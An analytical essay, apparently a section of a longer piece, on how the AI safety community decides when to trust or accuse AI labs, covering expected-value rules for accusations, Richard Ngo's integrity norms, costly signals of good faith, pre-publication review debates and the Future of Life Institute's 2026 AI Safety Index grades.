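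Ngo's explanation includes both fear and charity, but nearly all the first-hand evidence is about fear, ambition or loyalty. Earlier cases also show that charity and silence don't always go together. Alexander and Hoffman criticised OpenAI publicly while assuming that its founders meant well. The Amodeis kept quiet in public about some of Altman's tactics that they reportedly condemned in private, so their silence did not come from a charitable view of him.

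The norms affected what people could comfortably say about motives, as Shimi found when he had to change his title. They may also have encouraged some people to trust the labs for longer than they should have. But nobody has shown that the norms caused the silence. The best evidence would be people who had concluded that a lab's leader was deceiving them, felt safe enough to say so, and kept quiet because they thought they ought to assume good faith. Ngo is not an example, since by his own account he avoided reaching that conclusion about Altman until he heard about the chip factories.

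## When to assume good faith: proposed rules for judging labs

Several members of the AI safety community have proposed rules for how much good faith to extend when a lab makes a new promise or has a new accident. They disagree partly about how often labs mislead people, and partly about whether it is worse to accuse an honest lab or to trust a dishonest one.

### A rule for accusations

Suppose a critic suspects a lab of misconduct and must either accuse it or stay silent. Let p be the probability that the misconduct is real, B the benefit of exposing real misconduct, and C the harm done by a false accusation. B and C include effects on everyone, not just the critic. An accusation produces B with probability p and C with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pB − (1 − p)C. Silence has a value of zero. The critic should therefore accuse when the expected value of accusing is positive,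 which happens when p is greater than C/(B + C).

If B is four times C, the threshold is 20%. That might be about right for a charge that a large company is hiding a failed safety test, since an innocent company can clear itself by publishing the test. The threshold rises to 80% if C is four times B, which might suit a charge of fraud against a junior researcher, who could lose a career over it and has no press office to help respond.

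In the earlier example of five incidents at a lab, a reader who forgot each incident before the next never got past 18%, and would not accuse the lab with a threshold of either 20% or 80%. A reader who remembered all five reached 78%, and would accuse it with the 20% threshold but not the 80% one. Two people who agree completely about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether to accuse the lab because their thresholds differ.

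B depends on whether listeners believe the charge, so thinking that AI could kill everyone does not by itself justify setting B so high that the threshold falls almost to zero. If critics make many accusations that each have a 20% chance of being right, about four in five will be false, and listeners will start to ignore them all, including the true ones.

### Asking before accusing

A critic can also ask the lab for evidence. As an invented example, suppose B and C are both 10, and the time and goodwill lost by asking count as 1. Suppose also that an innocent lab can always produce the evidence, and a guilty one can fake it convincingly a quarter of the time. The critic accuses the lab only if it produces no convincing evidence.

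| Probability of misconduct | Accuse now | Ask first | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 40% | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% | 8 | 5.75 | 0 |

With these numbers, asking is the best choice when the probability of misconduct is between about 13% and 72%. At lower probabilities asking isn't worth the trouble, and at higher ones it mainly gives a guilty lab a chance to talk its way out of blame. Most of the doubts people had about the labs probably fell within that range.

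The result depends on innocent labs being able to answer. If half of them would refuse, perhaps to protect trade secrets, then asking at 40% and accusing every lab that refuses is worth −1, which is worse than staying silent. A good question is therefore easy for an honest lab to answer but not for a dishonest one. "Are you committed to safety?" fails because any lab can say yes. "Have you released all your former employees from their non-disparagement agreements?" is much better because those employees can contradict a false answer.

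A charitable critic can also keep asking a lab questions for years without reaching a conclusion, because each partial answer invites another question. It helps to say in advance what would count as an answer and when one is due.

### Ngo's rules for individuals

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo proposes rules for people who work in AI safety as well as for the companies. He wants individuals to ask for honest public conversations about what went wrong, and to consider people's willingness to have them when deciding whom to work for, fund or associate with. He does not want a tribunal, because he thinks the community has no institution reliable enough to run one.

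Ngo asks people to state the beliefs behind their big decisions, and to say publicly when those beliefs turn out to be false or when their decisions come to rest on different ones. His example is Anthropic's supposed intention not to advance AI capabilities. He argues that if Dario Amodei had discussed it in public, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began to push the frontier. Ngo says that no employee had publicly resigned over the change when he wrote. He prefers individual statements to joint ones because nobody in particular has to answer for a joint statement.

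Sam Marks of Anthropic gave a good example of such a statement in his replies to Ngo. He said that his main aim was not to put Anthropic ahead of its rivals, and that one test of this was whether he would be glad for every AI developer to read his research. He also volunteered that he had been publishing less of it, which he called "maybe a bad sign". Some of the unpublished work was routine, and some involved company secrets or would have helped competitors. Readers can't check all of this, but they can ask him about it next year.

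People can defeat the rule by choosing beliefs that are unlikely to fail a test. An employee who says "I will leave if the company stops caring about safety" has committed to almost nothing, while "I will leave if the company trains a model without the safeguards its policy required in January" is much harder to evade, even if the company rewrites the policy in February. But a person who makes a clear commitment and breaks it will look worse than someone who never made one, so the rule will discourage clear commitments unless people also criticise vagueness.

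Ngo also asks influential people to write honest retrospectives. He gives Paul Christiano some credit for writing one about RLHF, though he found it defensive. He hopes that others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, will write theirs. The weakness of retrospectives is that authors judge themselves, often from memory. A retrospective is more useful when the author quotes what they wrote at the time, as Nate Soares did when he added a note to his 2015 welcome to OpenAI.

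Ngo's most contentious proposal is that the community should, by default, treat appeals to counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened otherwise) as rationalisation when the counterfactuals are very hard to evaluate. For example, a researcher at a lab may say that if they hadn't done their work, someone less careful would have. Ngo would make an exception for people who have shown a lot of integrity, for instance enough that others can be confident they would report their employer's misconduct.

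Lukas, who had pressed Ngo for evidence that people were rationalising, agreed that counterfactuals are hard and that rationalisation is probably common, but he still preferred a world in which people do their best to reason about counterfactuals. He thought enforcing Ngo's norm would take "way too much conformism" and exclude too many potentially good strategies. Ngo answered that the alignment community had already become rigid, and that people who could not find a better approach should go sit on a beach instead of contributing to an unhealthy one. Lukas replied that their leaving would do harm if, as he believed, the community's work did more good than bad.

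Lukas makes the stronger case in this exchange. Honest people also appeal to untestable counterfactuals, because the effects of AI research are hard to know. Suppose that 30% of researchers are rationalising, and that 90% of those who are and 60% of those who aren't make such appeals. Hearing one should raise the probability that a researcher is rationalising from 30% to only 39%. Ngo's default would also apply to critics, since the claim that OpenAI made the world more dangerous depends on what would have happened without it. Somebody would also have to decide who has enough integrity for the exception. If the main proof of integrity is having criticised one's employer, people who honestly think their employer is doing well can't qualify.

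Another commenter questioned whether worry about rationalisation should lead to Ngo's approach. If people can't trust their own reasoning, the commenter argued, they should rely more on standard methods that others can check, such as ordinary economics. The commenter compared this to Calvinists, who believed that human nature was thoroughly corrupt and so read the Bible systematically and literally. Ngo wants people to think about character and about what would happen if others copied them, which is harder to check than a calculation. But someone can also get whatever answer they want from a standard calculation by inventing the inputs.

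Ngo's remaining advice is easier to follow. He compares a researcher who joins a race in order to slow it later with a fund manager who admits that the market is a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. The plan could work, but many others have the same one, and their buying makes the bubble bigger. He therefore suggests that people choose as if for a much wider group. Someone deciding whether to join a lab would ask what happens if everyone with similar reasons joins too. He also warns against taking generosity as proof of trustworthiness, since Sam Bankman-Fried gave away a lot of money. He is more impressed by people who stand up to the powerful when few around them do, or who give up money, prestige or power.

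### Which signals should count

Another proposal, from a 2026 LessWrong post, is also based on giving something up. Its author thought people still treated the labs as good-faith actors partly because they knew so many decent people who worked there. But a lab's leaders may sincerely believe that their company is the safest one to build superintelligence, which gives them a reason to use any tactic they could defend if caught, such as leaving an important item out of a report or giving outside investigators a narrow question. The author wanted people to relax their suspicion only when a lab did something that would be hard to explain without good faith.

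The post lists examples, starting with those the author considered the strongest evidence. Each comes with the author's guess at the probability that at least one leading lab would do it within a year.

| Action | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consistently support a US bill for a pause, conditional on international agreement | 1% |
| Spend over 1% of training compute on drawing out models' full abilities in tests, and leave a sixfold safety margin | 5% |
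| Give up the right to approve what outside evaluators publish | 10% |
| Increase its funding of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' joint safety body, more than a hundredfold | 30% |
| Publish an account of an incident before an outsider discovers it | 20% |
| Back a binding law against its commercial interests, of a kind it had opposed | 40% |
| Support the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress | 60% |

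Essays, noncommittal statements and promises to do better would not count, because an insincere lab can produce them almost as easily as a sincere one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is sincere. If 95% of sincere labs and 90% of insincere ones would publish a thoughtful essay about risk, reading one raises that estimate to 51%. If 30% of sincere labs and 3% of insincere ones would let evaluators publish without approval, seeing a lab do so raises the estimate from 50% to 91%.

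If a sincere lab would have only a 2% chance of supporting a pause bill, and an insincere one would never do it, a lab's failure to support one barely lowers the estimated chance that it is sincere, from 50% to 49.5%. The absence of the items at the top of the list is therefore a poor reason to distrust a lab, even though any of them would be an excellent reason to trust it. The middle items are better tests because an honest lab could reasonably be expected to pass some of them.

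Some of these actions may also be smaller sacrifices than they seem. A small contribution can still be small after a hundredfold increase, and a large company may gain from a law that burdens its smaller rivals more. Critics should ask how much this particular lab gave up. By that standard, Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to hold back new models is some evidence of good faith, even though it isn't on the list.

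The author acknowledged two dangers in a more hostile approach. Employees who expect the public to shame them for having worked at a lab may be less willing to blow the whistle. And if critics press hardest on the labs that disclose most, every lab will learn to disclose less. The author still thought the community was much too lenient, and believed people could put more pressure on companies without making individual employees feel persecuted. That may be difficult in practice, because the OpenAI employee who described years of anxiety about LessWrong's criticism was reacting to arguments about the company, not to personal attacks.

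Ignoring statements that are easy to make altogether would also undermine Ngo's approach, which depends on people stating their beliefs. An essay is weak evidence that a lab is sincere, but critics can compare it with what the lab does later. They can therefore encourage labs to publish plans without trusting the labs more for doing so.

### How strict critics should be with themselves

Gabriel Alfour, who in 2023 accused much of the community of lying, argues in *How to think about enemies* that nice, clever people often lose because they refuse to recognise that they have opponents. By an enemy he means someone whose lasting interests oppose one's own and with whom one doesn't expect to reconcile soon, though not necessarily someone stupid or evil. His example is Greenpeace, which he considers an enemy of anyone who wants to fight climate change with nuclear power and carbon markets. He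 compares the relationship to chess, where each side tries to win but keeps to the rules. He thinks enemies can negotiate, and do so more readily when both have some power.

This is close to what Scott Alexander called "hard" conflict theory, and it would let a critic oppose a lab without insulting its staff. But Alfour calls it meekness when people ask whether they should steelman Greenpeace first. One reader spent five minutes looking up why Greenpeace opposes some market solutions and found a serious reason: a rich country could pay a poor country's dictator a billion dollars to do permanent damage to the environment there.

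Another reader thought Alfour's conclusion was probably right but that he hadn't shown it. Alfour's main evidence was a 2019 letter to the US Congress that Greenpeace USA had signed with more than 600 other organisations. The letter was mostly about fossil fuels, and Greenpeace might have accepted parts of it as a compromise. The reader proposed that anyone whose writing is likely to make people think worse of a real organisation should cite sources as a journalist would. In this reader's experience, nearly every group that argues about politics sets its standards for criticising opponents too low. The reader guessed that stricter standards would make a community's criticism more effective.

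Alfour called this a "selective demand for rigour" that would make everyone look better than they are. He has a point. Suppose people know ten good and ten bad things about a lab, and can document four of each. If they may repeat everything good but only the documented bad things, the public will hear ten good things and four bad ones. Applying the same standard to praise removes the bias, because the public then hears four of each. Recommending a lab as a place to work would then require the same standard of evidence as warning against it.

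Alfour connected the forum's manners with its help for the labs. He thought that people who had seen OpenAI as an enemy in 2020 would have expected a company racing towards AGI to use all its research to get there, including research it called safety work, and so would have been warier of recommending jobs on its safety teams. The other reader answered that one could be more negative about OpenAI and still demand good evidence. These positions are compatible, because someone can predict that a company will follow its interests and still ask for sources for claims about what it has already done.

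Hostility itself may be dangerous, which is another argument for restraint. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* describes how promoting enmity could lead to conflict, and conflict to catastrophe. Its author concedes that it is hard to judge how much any one statement contributes, or whether the benefits of open discussion outweigh the harm, but thinks people can sometimes get those benefits without the hostility. A critic who expects a race between hostile labs to be especially dangerous should include this risk in C. The risk is a better reason to avoid needless insults than to keep quiet about a broken promise, because rivals could also trust each other less once they find out the broken promise was hidden.

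Ngo himself had urged a more cooperative approach in an earlier essay, while he worked at OpenAI. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members intend. For instance, it raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and favours people who share its concerns when giving out jobs and grants. He argued that the world has strong defences against anyone who seems to be gaining power, regardless of their motives. People look at who ends up with more control because they know that arguments are often excuses.

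The public, then, already distrusts the safety community in the way that the community's critics want it to distrust the labs. A campaign to shut down a company or direct its research will meet the same distrust, even if the campaigners are right. Ngo recommended work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much power. He also warned people against believing that it is their job to ensure that AI goes well, because this belief leads them to try to control everybody else and to respond to each failure by seeking more control. One commenter wanted the community to also get better at winning power struggles, but admitted that this would be uncooperative.

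Ngo's two pieces differ in tone, but in both he argues that stated motives deserve little weight. In the earlier essay he wanted his own side to seek less control, while in 2026 he wanted its members to confront each other about the power they had already gained. Informing the public about a lab's conduct is consistent with both recommendations, provided that the people doing so do not then ask to be put in charge.

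### Showing a draft to the lab

Critics who want to avoid making false accusations can show a draft to the organisation they are criticising. People on the EA Forum argued about this practice after Rob Bensinger published a challenge in December 2022 on behalf of his MIRI colleagues Yudkowsky and Soares. OpenAI had recently posted its plan for alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan, which relied on relatively unaligned AI to help align AI, but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans, leaving out sensitive details if necessary.

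MIRI wanted written plans because a lab has to put its most important assumptions in one place to write one. Outsiders can then look for contradictions, and everyone can see when the lab changes its mind. An honest lab should have been able to meet this request for evidence. But Bensinger also reported Yudkowsky's impression that neither company had any plan, public or secret, which was a claim about what was happening inside them.

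One reader asked why MIRI had not sent them a draft, which would have been polite and might have worked better. Another, who had interviewed many people who write on LessWrong and the EA Forum, opposed making this a norm. This reader said the expectation had already kept important criticism from appearing, because it doubled or tripled the effort of writing about an organisation. Bensinger wanted sending a draft to be optional. He thought many people with good questions would give up if they first had to find the right person and get through a long email exchange. He argued that it could be better for people to make mistakes in public and let others correct them in the comments.

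Bensinger's most persistent critic replied that MIRI was a poor example of a nervous outsider. People took its views seriously whatever it wrote, it paid staff to do this work, and it could reach the labs more easily than most readers could. The critic would have been very surprised if either company had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if it had no agreed written plan. An email might have shown which was true. Bensinger said he would publicise any correction from the labs, and that people should trust MIRI less if its guess was wrong.

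Both have a case, and the right rule probably depends on who is writing and what they claim. A well-known organisation that makes claims about what a lab is doing in private should usually check with the lab first, because a mistake will spread widely and sending an email takes little effort. A newcomer who quotes a lab's published policy and explains why it is inadequate has nothing private to check, so a duty to consult the lab mostly adds delay and fear.

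Consulting a lab before publication can also soften what people write. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's 2017 account of its grant in advance, and readers could not tell whether the review had changed anything important. Critics can limit this by sending the lab only their factual claims, with a short deadline, and publishing its answer next to the criticism. The lab can then correct errors but cannot negotiate over the conclusion.

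### Scorecards

A critic who compares all the labs by the same standard is less likely to pick on one because it is famous or unusually open. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large risks from technology, publishes such a comparison, the *AI Safety Index*, about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The evidence, collected up to 3 June, came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, including the three frontier labs.

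| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall | C+ | C | C |

Meta came fourth with a D+. China's Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Existential safety was the weakest area. The Future of Life Institute wrote that no company scored above C− in this area, though the highest grade in its table is D+. Fortune (2025) reported that companies' grades for existential safety in the previous index were all Ds and Fs, and quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that reviewers found this "kind of jarring".

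The experts also compared what the companies said with what they did. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. It found that reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to safety practice. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

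Scorecards partly avoid punishing labs for openness, because the AI Safety Index gives companies marks for disclosure and little credit if they disclose nothing. But ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a lab can improve its grade by publishing more about practices that remain inadequate. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out, the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

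An overall grade can also hide what matters most to a reader. Converted to the index's numbers, Anthropic's grades outside existential safety average 2.8, slightly better than a B−, but its grade for existential safety is a D+, or 1.3. Somebody mainly worried about extinction should look at the D+ and pay little attention to the overall C+. Small changes in the overall grade also mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, only 0.02 short of a C+, in an edition that added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

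The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral judge of AI companies, because a company can lose marks for disagreeing with it about policy. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which protects reviewers who grade a powerful company harshly but prevents readers from seeing how much the seven reviewers agreed.

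Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported testing the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. A lab can't raise its score by writing a better policy. But the test measures only how well the safeguards resist attack, not whether a lab will keep a promise to stop.

The Future of Life Institute hopes that visible, comparable grades will create enough reputational pressure to counteract companies' commercial incentive to neglect safety. There is little sign yet that they do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but the four highest-ranked companies all weakened their promises to pause despite the index's earlier editions. If Anthropic declines the index's recommendation to restore its promise, the only penalty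 is another disappointing grade about six months later.
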